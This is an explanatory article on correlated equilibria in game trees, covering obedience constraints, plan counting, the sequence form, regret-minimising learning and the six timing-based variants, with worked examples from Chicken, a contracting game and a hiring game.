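# Correlated equilibrium in extensive-form games: computing and learning it as the game tree grows

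## Recommendation devices, game trees and regret

A correlated equilibrium is a way to coordinate players whose interests partly conflict. A trusted device draws a combination of actions at random, from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player their own part of it. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can do better by disobeying while the others obey. Robert Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* introduced the idea in 1974, and it is now a standard tool of game theory.

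When all players move once, at the same time, finding a correlated equilibrium is a routine calculation. But auctions, negotiations and card games unfold over several moves, and players learn only some of what happens along the way. A strategy for such a game must cover every situation that could arise, so the calculation can become too large to carry out.

### Games in matrix form

A game in matrix form (or normal form) consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. With two players, the payoffs fit into a matrix where one player picks the row and the other picks the column. When the outcome is random, players care about their expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by probability.

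In Chicken, a small example, two drivers approach the same crossing, and each can yield or dare. If both yield, each gets 6. If one dares and the other yields, the daring driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, they crash and each gets 0.

The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium. Each player independently chooses a strategy, either one action or a lottery over actions (a mixed strategy), and no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, which favors the driver who dares. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, yielding gives an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4⅔ and daring gives 7 × 2/3 = 4⅔, so neither driver has a reason to change. This equilibrium treats the drivers alike, but they crash with probability 1/9.

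### What the device adds

Now suppose a device chooses one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only that driver's action. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) used this game and device as an illustration.

| Outcome (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs | Probability with the device | Probability in the mixed Nash equilibrium |
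|---|---|---|---|
| yield, yield | 6, 6 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| yield, dare | 2, 7 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| dare, yield | 7, 2 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| dare, dare | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/9 |

In two of the three possible draws, a driver receives the recommendation to yield. The other driver yields in one of these draws and dares in the other, so yielding brings (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring brings (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Obeying is therefore better. A driver who receives the recommendation to dare can infer that the other driver will yield. Obeying is again better, since daring brings 7 and yielding brings 6. Before the draw, each driver expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

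Each driver yields two times in three under both arrangements, so the whole gain comes from how the device coordinates their actions. Privacy matters just as much, because if the device announced its draw aloud, a driver who heard that both should yield would dare and take 7 instead of 6.

A device cannot always improve the players' payoffs. Aumann's counterexample is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has one action that is better whatever the other does. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, but if only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. A coin toss that picks which player defects would give each an average of 3. But the player picked to cooperate gets 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting, so that player will defect too. Correlation also cannot help in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's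 loss.

In the 1974 version, the players observed signals and chose how to act on them. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a retrospective under the original title, describe an example that contains the four outcomes of Chicken and one more action for each player. The device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. Player 1 dares after A, player 2 dares after C, and otherwise they yield. Replacing each signal with the action it leads to gives the device in the table. This replacement always works because an action that is best after each of several signals is also best for a player who knows only that one of those signals occurred. So a device only needs to send recommended actions.

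Aumann's 1987 paper also gives an interpretation of correlated equilibrium that needs no device. If the players start from the same probabilities over states of the world, and each always maximises expected payoff given their own information, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray review laboratory experiments with a mediator in which a vast majority of subjects followed the recommendations, though the subjects' reasons are hard to separate.

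### The obedience inequalities

Write p(a, s) for the probability that the device recommends action a to player i and the combination s to everyone else, and uᵢ(a, s) for player i's payoff. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every action a and every alternative b,

Σₛ p(a, s) · (uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s)) ≥ 0.

The sum runs over all combinations s of the other players' actions. When a player receives recommendation a, the conditional probability that the others received s is p(a, s) divided by the total probability of a. Obedience requires a to have at least as high an expected payoff as b under these conditional probabilities. Multiplying both sides by the total probability of a removes the division and gives the inequality above, which is linear in the unknowns p(a, s).

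In Chicken there are four inequalities. Let p(yd) stand for the probability that player 1 yields and player 2 dares, and so on for the other outcomes. For player 1 they are

- after "yield": 2·p(yd) ≥ p(yy)
- after "dare": p(dy) ≥ 2·p(dd)

and player 2 has the same pair with p(yd) and p(dy) exchanged.

Linear conditions on a list of unknowns make up a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently even with many thousands of unknowns. A 2026 tutorial on learning in games gives the size of this program in the chapter *Introduction*. If player i has |Aᵢ| actions, the program has ∏|Aᵢ| variables, one for each combination of actions, and Σ|Aᵢ|(|Aᵢ| − 1) obedience constraints. The variables are probabilities, so they must also be nonnegative and sum to one. A game with two players and ten actions each has 100 variables and 180 obedience constraints, while one with ten such players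 has ten billion variables but only 900 obedience constraints.

These few constraints are enough because a player's gain from any rule that turns recommendations into actions is the sum of the gains after each separate recommendation. If no single replacement of one action by another is profitable, no combination of replacements is either. The constraints therefore cover all 10¹⁰ rules available to a player with ten actions.

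A linear program can also find a good equilibrium by maximising any weighted sum of payoffs. In Chicken, the total payoff is 12·p(yy) + 9·(p(yd) + p(dy)). Adding the two players' "yield" inequalities gives p(yy) ≤ p(yd) + p(dy), so both drivers can yield together at most half the time, and the total can be at most 10.5. A device reaches this bound if it recommends (yield, yield) with probability 1/2 and each of the two outcomes where only one driver yields with probability 1/4, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25.

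Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium with independent recommendations, so at least one correlated equilibrium always exists. A mixture of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, but this is not generally true of Nash equilibria. Independence requires p(a, s) to be the product of the players' separate probabilities, and because those probabilities are unknowns, the problem is in general no longer a linear program.

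### Deciding before the recommendation arrives

Under a weaker concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must choose in advance whether to commit to the device's recommendation or pick an action without hearing it. Forges and Ray illustrate the difference with a game that Moulin and Vial published in 1978.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
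| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), which gives each player 3. A device could instead draw one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. A player who commits to this device expects (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4, while a player who refuses when the other commits expects at most 8/3. The device is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it gives both players more than the correlated equilibrium does.

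Without the commitment, the device is no longer an equilibrium. When it recommends Bottom, the row player knows that the column player will go Right, and switching to Top raises the row player's payoff from 2 to 4. The device recommends Bottom one time in three, so the row player gains 2/3 on average. The column player gains the same amount by switching from Middle to Left. The equilibrium gap, usually written ε, is the most that any player can gain on average by an allowed deviation. It depends on which deviations are allowed, so the diagonal device has a gap of zero as a coarse correlated equilibrium and 2/3 as a correlated equilibrium.

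### Game trees

Extensive-form games are the standard model for play over time. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the model as a tree in which either one player picks the outgoing branch at a node or chance picks it with known probabilities. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, where each player receives a payoff.

In a small example tree, chance first decides whether a building job is easy or hard, with probability 1/2 each. A contractor inspects the site, learns which it is, and either bids or declines. If the contractor bids, the client, who cannot tell whether the job is easy or hard, either accepts the bid or demands a discount. If the client demands a discount, the contractor either agrees or walks away. The payoffs are as follows, with the contractor's first.

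| How play ends | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor declines | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The client accepts the bid | 4, 2 | 1, 2 |
| The contractor agrees to a discount | 2, 4 | −1, 4 |
| The contractor walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The tree has eight leaves and seven other nodes: one for chance, four for the contractor and two for the client. The client's two nodes, one after a bid on an easy job and one after a bid on a hard job, form a single information set, a group of decision points that the player to move cannot tell apart. The client must therefore act the same way, or with the same probabilities, at both. The contractor always knows the kind of job, so each of the contractor's four nodes is its own information set.

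A game has perfect recall if no player forgets their own past moves or anything they once observed, a definition close to the one in slides for the same course on MIT OpenCourseWare. Formally, all nodes in an information set must share the same history of that player's own observations and actions. The contractor in the example has perfect recall. Suppose instead that the contracting firm, treated as one player, sent a colleague to handle the discount talks without telling them what the inspection had found. The two later nodes would merge into one information set, and the firm would have forgotten something it knew. A lack of perfect recall can by itself make a game intractable to solve, and most work on equilibria in trees assumes perfect recall.

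A plan, or pure strategy, names one action for every information set of a player. "Bid on either job, agree to a discount on an easy one, walk away on a hard one" is a plan for the contractor. So is "decline every job, but agree to any discount", even though a contractor who declines every job is never asked for a discount. A reduced plan leaves out such unreachable instructions. The contractor has 2⁴ = 16 plans and 9 reduced plans, and each further information set multiplies the number of plans.

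Any game tree can be turned into a matrix by listing each player's plans. Here the matrix has one row for each of the contractor's plans and one column for each of the client's two, and each cell contains the payoffs averaged over chance. If the contractor follows the first plan above and the client demands a discount, the contractor gets 2 on an easy job and nothing on a hard one, or 1 on average. The client gets 2 on average. Aumann's definition applies directly to this matrix, with a device that recommends a complete plan to each player before play begins. A device can also recommend one move at a time, which changes what a player knows when deciding whether to obey.

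Players who randomise independently can avoid long lists of plans. A behaviour strategy gives probabilities for the actions at each information set and draws afresh each time play reaches one. For the contractor this takes four numbers, while a lottery over all 16 plans takes fifteen. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall the two methods can produce the same distributions over leaves, so an independent player loses nothing by using the shorter one. A recommendation device can't generally be shortened this way, because separate probabilities for each player leave out the matching between players, which in Chicken accounted for the entire difference between expected payoffs of 4⅔ and 5.

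### Regret

The same idea of a profitable deviation also serves to judge a record of past play. Suppose a player faces the same game for T rounds, and let uₜ(a) be the payoff that action a would have brought in round t, given what the others did. The player actually chose aₜ. Take a set Φ of deviations, each a rule φ that turns one action into another. The player's Φ-regret is the average amount that the best single rule in Φ would have added:

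max over φ in Φ of (1/T) · Σₜ (uₜ(φ(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)).

The player must apply the same rule to every round in the record. Many papers report total regret instead of dividing by T; if the total grows like √T, the average shrinks like 1/√T. Greenwald and Jafari defined an early form of Φ-regret for matrix games in *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*. Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008) applied it to a wider class of games, including game trees, in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*.

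External regret is the weakest version in common use. Its set Φ contains only constant rules, such as "always play action 3", so it compares the player's record with the best fixed action in hindsight. Swap regret is at the other extreme, with every possible rule in Φ. The gap between them can be large. Suppose a learner cycles through three actions, playing action 1 when only action 2 pays, then action 2 when only action 1 pays, then action 3 when only action 3 pays. If each paying action pays 1, the learner earns 100 over 300 rounds. Any fixed action would have earned the same, so external regret is zero. Exchanging actions 1 and 2 throughout would have earned 300, the maximum possible, so swap regret is 2/3 per round. The tutorial's *Introduction* gives a three-action example of this type. Gordon and his co-authors note that, in practice, a learner with no external regret can see that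 a′ would have done better on average over the rounds when it played a, and still never switch.

These two sets of deviations match the two equilibrium concepts for matrix games. A player who must decide whether to follow the device before hearing its recommendation can deviate only by a constant rule, while a player who decides afterwards can use any rule. If every player has small regret against one of these sets, the empirical distribution of their joint play is an approximate equilibrium of the corresponding kind.

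In a tree, deviation rules map plans to plans instead of actions to actions, and the set of all rules becomes far larger than the set of constant ones. The contractor has 16 plans, so there are 16 constant rules but 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, rules in total. Much of the research on trees concerns sets between these two, such as the trigger deviations, in which a player obeys until one particular recommendation arrives and follows a plan of their own from there on.

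### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and PPAD

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Theorists treat this as the dividing line between practical and impractical algorithms, although a polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow if the power is high. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. A problem can be NP-hard without needing exponential time. In October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog, an OpenAI model found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, in roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial.

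PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but finding one can be hard. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard even with two players, as Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. Researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm in general, but this too is unproven, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) attach the condition "unless PPAD = P" to one of their conclusions in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*.

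For a two-player game in matrix form, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and finding one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. By contrast, linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium, or one with the highest total payoff, in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. But the natural input for a game played over time is its tree, and a matrix with one row per plan can be exponentially larger than that tree.

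## How fast the number of strategies grows with the tree

The linear program for a correlated equilibrium has one variable for every combination of the players' plans, so whether it is small enough to write down depends on the number of plans. Counting the plans takes a few lines of arithmetic and requires knowing what each player can do and observe, but not the payoffs.

### Counting plans

The number of full plans is the product of the numbers of actions at the player's information sets. Reduced plans need a recursion, because an early action can rule out later choices. Let r(j) be the number of ways a player can plan from information set j onward. Then

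r(j) = Σₐ ∏ r(j′),

where the sum runs over the actions a at j, and the product over the player's next information sets j′ that can arise after a. If none can arise, the product is 1. If several information sets can come first, their counts multiply.

The counts for different actions add up because the player takes only one of them. A player who cannot know in advance which information set will arise needs an instruction for each, so the counts for different information sets multiply. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of a small tree in which one player has four two-way choices. At the player's first choice, one action leads to one of two further choices, depending on the opponent, and the other leads to a single further choice. The player therefore has 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 reduced plans,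 compared with 2⁴ = 16 full ones. In the building example, a contractor who declines has nothing more to decide, while one who bids has one two-way choice. Each kind of job therefore allows 1 + 2 = 3 ways to play, which gives the 3 × 3 = 9 reduced plans counted earlier.

The number of reduced plans depends more on what a player can learn during the game than on how often the player moves. With 30 kinds of job instead of two, the contractor's tree would have only 120 leaves, but the contractor would have 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, reduced plans. A player who makes ten two-way choices in a row and observes nothing in between has 2¹⁰²³ full plans but only 1,024 reduced ones, one for each path.

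Now suppose two players play a 2×2 game such as Chicken d times, and both see both actions after every round. Each round multiplies the number of leaves by four, so the tree has 4ᵈ leaves. Each player has one information set in the first round, four in the second, sixteen in the third and so on, for a total of (4ᵈ − 1)/3. A reduced plan chooses one of two actions in the first round, then a reduced plan for the remaining d − 1 rounds after each of the opponent's two possible actions. The number of reduced plans per player is therefore r(d) = 2 · r(d − 1)², with r(0) = 1, which gives r(d) = 2^(2ᵈ − 1).

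| Rounds | Leaves | Information sets per player | Full plans per player | Reduced plans per player | Variables in the linear program (reduced plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 21 | 2²¹ ≈ 2.1 million | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 256 | 85 | 2⁸⁵ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 32,768 | 2³⁰ ≈ 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 1,024 | 341 | 2³⁴¹ ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁰² | 2³¹ ≈ 2.1 billion | 2⁶² ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

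Leaving out instructions for unreachable decision points greatly reduces the number of strategies, but the number still grows roughly as 2 to the power of the square root of the number of leaves.

### Methods that need the whole list

With three rounds, the linear program has 16,384 variables and 32,512 obedience constraints, which standard software can handle. With four rounds, it has about 2.1 billion constraints and up to 70 trillion nonzero coefficients. With five rounds, storing the solution alone would take 37 billion gigabytes at eight bytes per probability. So for this family of games, the direct method stops working somewhere between 64 and 256 leaves.

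Many learning methods keep one weight per plan and raise the weights of plans that would have done well. These methods can handle slightly larger trees. With five rounds, the weights take up 17 gigabytes per player, which fits in a workstation's memory, but every update has to go through two billion of them. A sixth round raises the requirement to 74 billion gigabytes.

Achieving low swap regret takes even more computation. Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* introduced the standard method, which combines learners that have low external regret. A player with N plans runs one learner for each plan. In every round, each learner proposes a lottery over all N plans, and learner i's lottery becomes row i of an N × N matrix Q. The player then finds a lottery p with p = pQ and plays according to it. This condition means that drawing a plan i from p and then following learner i's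 lottery gives p again. Learner i receives the round's results scaled by the probability of plan i, which lets it learn whether another plan would have done better in place of plan i. The total swap regret is at most the sum of the N external regrets.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, the method takes on the order of N log N/ε² rounds to bring average swap regret down to ε, compared with log N/ε² for external regret. For the five-round game with ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is about 5 × 10¹⁴ rounds for swap regret and 200,000 for external regret. Each round of the swap-regret method also involves a matrix with 2⁶² entries. Anagnostides and colleagues note that swap-regret methods of this kind depend on the number of plans being polynomial in the size of the game's description. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) gives a newer reduction that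 does not require a finite set of actions.

Minimizing external regret therefore takes a modest number of rounds. The only obstacle is the length of the list of weights, which a shorter description of a player's strategy avoids.

### The sequence form

A sequence consists of a player's own actions along one path of the tree, so a player has at most as many sequences as the tree has nodes. The contractor with 30 kinds of job has 121 sequences, including the empty sequence, and each player in the five-round game has 683.

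The sequence form describes a strategy by giving every sequence σ a weight x(σ), the probability that the player chooses all the actions in it when given the chance. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from there must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. For the contractor on an easy job, this means

- x(bid) + x(decline) = 1
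- x(bid, agree) + x(bid, walk away) = x(bid).

A player's expected payoff is a sum over all leaves. Each leaf contributes its payoff times the probability of the chance moves leading to it, times each player's weight for the sequence leading to it. If the other players' strategies are fixed, this sum is linear in x. It would not be linear in the probabilities of a behaviour strategy, because those are multiplied along each path. I. V. Romanovskii published an equivalent construction in Russian in 1962, which English-speaking researchers long overlooked. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed the sequence form into a practical tool in the 1990s. For two-player zero-sum games, it gives a linear program whose size is proportional to the size of the tree.

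These weights also show why Kuhn's theorem on behaviour strategies holds. For any lottery over plans, let x(σ) be the total probability of the plans that contain all the actions in σ. At each information set, the player can choose action a with probability x(σa)/x(σ), where σ is the sequence leading there. This behaviour strategy reaches every leaf with the same probability as the original lottery, whatever the other players do.

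Suppose the contractor always bids and tosses a coin before the game to decide whether to accept all discounts or refuse them all. Tossing the coin only when the client asks for a discount gives the same result. The early toss links the contractor's answers on easy and hard jobs, but this doesn't affect the result because only one kind of job arises in any play.

The argument needs perfect recall, which guarantees that a single sequence leads to each information set. The firm that sends an uninformed colleague to the discount talks lacks perfect recall. Half the time it might bid only on easy jobs and agree to a discount, and half the time bid only on hard jobs and walk away. A behaviour strategy could reproduce this only if the colleague agreed after every bid on an easy job and refused after every bid on a hard one, without knowing which kind of job it was.

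Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, measured the saving from the sequence form by running essentially the same Nash equilibrium algorithm on it and on the matrix of reduced plans, for trees with random payoffs. In these trees, the second player has the same numbers of information sets and reduced plans as a player in the repeated game.

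| Leaves | Average time with reduced plans | Average time with sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.017 s | 0.142 s |
| 64 | 0.71 s | 0.89 s |
| 128 | 25.4 s | 6.0 s |
| 256 | too large to store | 49.8 s |

The times come from a 400 MHz processor, so only the comparison still matters. On the smallest trees, listing the plans was actually faster.

### Best responses and counterfactual regret

Finding the best of two billion plans against fixed opponents does not require looking at them one by one. Start at the player's last information sets. For each action, add up the payoffs at the leaves it leads to, each multiplied by the probability that chance and the other players allow play to get there. Keep the best action, and carry its value back to the information set before it. In symbols,

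V(j) = maxₐ [g(j, a) + Σ V(j′)],

where g(j, a) is the weighted payoff from leaves that the player reaches after a without another choice. This is the counting recursion with a maximum in place of the sum and a sum in place of the product.

If the client accepts half of all bids and demands a discount on the rest, the contractor should agree to a discount on an easy job, which adds ½ · ½ · 2 = 0.5. Bidding on an easy job is then worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. On a hard job the contractor should walk away from a discount, so bidding is worth 0.25. The best plan is to bid on both, for an expected payoff of 1.75.

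Counterfactual regret minimisation extends this idea to learning. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues put an independent learner at every information set. After each round, the learner computes what each action would have earned if the player had tried to reach that point, again weighted by the probability that chance and the other players allow it. It subtracts the value of the mixture the player actually used and adds the difference to a running total for that action. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If no total is positive, the player chooses all actions with equal probability.

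Zinkevich and his co-authors proved that the player's external regret over whole plans is at most the sum of the positive local regrets. After T rounds the average is therefore at most

Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the range of the player's payoffs, |I| the number of the player's information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. In the five-round game, the player stores 682 running totals instead of two billion weights. With payoffs scaled to a range of 1, the bound is about 482/√T, so guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 takes about 2.3 billion rounds.

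In practice the method can do much better than this bound. Zinkevich and colleagues ran a version that samples the deals. Their game, a simplified two-player poker, had 1.65 × 10¹² states and 57 million information sets. After 2 billion rounds, the best opponent within the simplified game could win only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand. With these numbers, the general bound would still allow a regret larger than the whole range of payoffs, although the researchers also derived a tighter bound for poker.

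In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the record of play gives a coarse correlated equilibrium. The device picks a past round at random and draws each player's plan from the strategy that player used in that round. The 2⁶² combinations of plans in the five-round game are no obstacle to computing this kind of equilibrium.

### What a recommended plan reveals

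The compression fails when a correlation device gives players their plans before they decide whether to obey. A player who acts independently of the others can ignore links between instructions for situations that never arise in the same play of the game, but when the plan comes from the device, those instructions are also evidence about what the other players will do.

In two rounds of Chicken with the payoffs added up, a device can draw its recommendations from the table in the first example, which gives probability 1/3 to each outcome without a crash. A per-round device makes one draw for each round, so its second-round recommendation doesn't depend on what happened in the first. A per-history device makes one draw for the first round and a separate draw for each of the four ways that round can end. Both devices give each player a whole plan in advance. If the players obey, each leaf has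 the same probability under both devices, and each player's expected total payoff is 10.

The per-round device is an equilibrium, because nothing a player does in the first round can change the draw for the second. With the per-history device, a player can sometimes gain by deviating in the first round to reach a history with a better recommendation. Suppose a player's plan is to dare in the first round and yield in the second, but to dare again if both drivers yield in the first. The player can infer from the first recommendation to dare that the other driver will yield in that round. Obeying earns 7 in the first round and 4 on average in the second, for an average total of 11. Yielding instead earns 6, then 7 from daring against a driver who is certain to yield, for a total of 13. Averaged over all possible plans, the best deviation gains 32/81, or about 0.4.

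The probabilities of reaching each leaf are not enough to determine whether a device is an equilibrium. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges showed in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2008) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial number of constraints of the usual kind can describe the set of all correlated equilibria with whole-plan recommendations. If the device instead reveals each action only when its information set is reached, a player moving earlier cannot see later recommendations, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium.

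Even for whole plans, one solution can be easy to find when the program is huge. The per-round device works for any number of rounds. With five rounds it uses 3⁵ = 243 of the 2⁶² combinations, and finding it takes no more than solving Chicken once. More generally, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) show in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that every game with perfect recall has an exact equilibrium that uses fewer combinations than the square of the number of leaves. In the five-round tree, 233,245 combinations are enough for any payoffs.

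Checking such a list is also feasible. For each plan the device might recommend to a player, we can compute the player's best response to the plans it could have drawn for the others, weighted by their probabilities, by working back from the leaves. This takes time polynomial in the size of the list and the tree, even though the player has billions of possible deviations. Any difficulty lies in finding the right combinations, and we cannot tell how hard that is by counting the plans.

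## Choosing when the device gives its recommendations

The per-history device for two rounds of Chicken would be an equilibrium if it waited until the second round to give the second-round recommendations. Whether the same random draw is an equilibrium can therefore depend on when the players learn their parts of it. Researchers distinguish six versions of correlated equilibrium in game trees, according to what a player knows when deciding whether to obey and what happens after the player disobeys.

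### Six versions

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), the device gives each player a complete plan before play begins. This is Aumann's definition applied to the matrix of plans. A player can study the whole plan and replace it with any other.

In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), the device also draws complete plans at the start, but a player learns each recommended action only on reaching the information set where it applies. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) compares the recommendations to sealed envelopes, one for each information set. A player who disobeys a recommendation gets no more for the rest of the game.

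An agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE), which Françoise Forges proposed in 1993, treats a player as a team of agents, one at each information set, who all have the same payoff. Each agent can change only its own move. *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) points out that the agents still receive recommendations after one of them defects, and the others keep obeying.

Each of these has a coarse version, in which players decide whether to follow a recommendation before seeing it. In the normal-form version (NFCCE), a player either commits to an unseen plan before the game starts or plays without the device. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) introduced the extensive-form version (EFCCE), in which a player who reaches an information set must accept or refuse the next recommendation before seeing it. Accepting commits the player for that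 move only, while a player who refuses receives no further recommendations. In the agent-form version (AFCCE), refusing affects only one move.

| Version | What the player knows when deciding | After disobedience or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| NFCE | Their whole recommended plan | Plays any other plan |
| EFCE | Where they are, and the recommendations up to and including this move | Recommendations stop |
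| AFCE | The same as in an EFCE | Obeys all later recommendations |
| NFCCE | Only the device's probabilities | Receives no recommendations |
| EFCCE | Where they are, and the recommendations before this move | Recommendations stop |
| AFCCE | The same as in an EFCCE | Obeys all later recommendations |

Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, write all six conditions in a common form. For an EFCE, suppose that play has reached information set I and the device recommends action a. Let U(I, a) be the player's expected payoff from obeying from there on, and U(I, a → β) the expected payoff from following a fixed plan β instead. The device is an EFCE if

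U(I, a) ≥ U(I, a → β)

for every player, every I and a that can occur, and every β. For an EFCCE, the expectations depend on I but not on a. For an AFCE, β may change only the action at I. The two normal-form versions replace I and a with the whole recommended plan, or with no information at all.

An EFCE can also be defined by making the device part of the tree. In *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020), chance first draws the plans, and each player then sees the recommended action when they reach an information set. The device is an EFCE if everyone following their recommendations is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game.

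If every player moves just once, without observing anything first, the timing of the recommendations makes no difference. The first three versions then reduce to the ordinary correlated equilibrium and the other three to the coarse one.

### A hiring game

*Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* illustrates the effect of timing with a signalling game between a student and a professor, which Cheval and colleagues retell as a job application. Chance makes the applicant strong or weak, with probability 1/2 each. The applicant learns their type and sends either an eager or a generic letter. Either type can send either letter, and the choice of letter does not itself affect the payoffs. The company sees only the letter, then hires or rejects the applicant. The payoffs are as follows, with the applicant's first.

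| | Hire | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong applicant** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Weak applicant** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

If the letter carries no information, hiring brings the company (10 + 0)/2 = 5 on average and rejecting brings 6. The company will therefore hire only if it receives a letter that strong applicants are more likely than weak ones to send.

Suppose a device tosses a coin to choose which of the two letters is the password. It recommends that the company hire anyone who sends the password and reject anyone who sends the other letter. It recommends that a strong applicant send the password and that a weak applicant send a letter chosen by a second coin toss.

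This device is an EFCE when it gives its recommendations step by step. A strong applicant gets the job by obeying. A weak applicant who is told to send the eager letter has learned nothing about the password, so either letter brings 6 with probability 1/2, for an average of 3, and disobeying gains nothing. When the device tells the company to hire, the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, so hiring brings 6⅔ on average, against 6 for rejecting. When it tells the company to reject, the applicant must be weak, so rejecting is better. Strong applicants always get the job and weak ones get it half the time, so the applicant's expected payoff is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 and the company's is (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5.

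The arrangement depends on the weak applicant's ignorance. *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) notes more generally that hiding later recommendations makes it easier to get players to follow strategies that may hurt them, as long as they are indifferent about obeying.

The same device could instead reveal whole plans before chance picks the type. An applicant might receive the plan "send the eager letter if strong and the generic letter if weak". The applicant then knows which letter the strong type is told to send, and will send the eager letter in either case. This raises the applicant's expected payoff from 2 to 5. But if weak applicants copy strong ones, the company can't use the letter to tell them apart, and it does better to reject everyone.

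The same collapse happens in every NFCE of this game. An applicant who knows the whole plan can work out how likely each letter is to lead to a job, and these probabilities are the same for both types. Both types want the letter with the better chance, so they get the job with the same probability q. The company's expected payoff is 5q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − q. It can get 6 by rejecting everyone, so q must be zero. The applicant therefore gets 0 and the company gets 6, for a total of 6 compared with 10 under the step-by-step device.

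### How the versions are related

The main chain of inclusions is

Nash ⊂ NFCE ⊂ EFCE ⊂ EFCCE ⊂ NFCCE.

A Nash equilibrium is an NFCE in which the device draws each player's plan independently. The other inclusions hold because a player who knows less has fewer ways to profit from disobedience. Any deviation in an EFCE is also open to a player who knows the whole plan, since that player can ignore the instructions for later moves. A player who refuses an envelope unopened does the same as one who opens it and ignores its instruction. A player who rejects the device before play does the same as one who refuses the first envelope they come to. Farina and colleagues proved the last two inclusions when they introduced the EFCCE.

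All of these inclusions can be strict. The hiring game has an EFCE that is not an NFCE. Moulin and Vial's game has an EFCCE that is not an EFCE. Its players move only once, so EFCCE and EFCE reduce to coarse and ordinary correlated equilibrium, and its diagonal device is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not an ordinary one.

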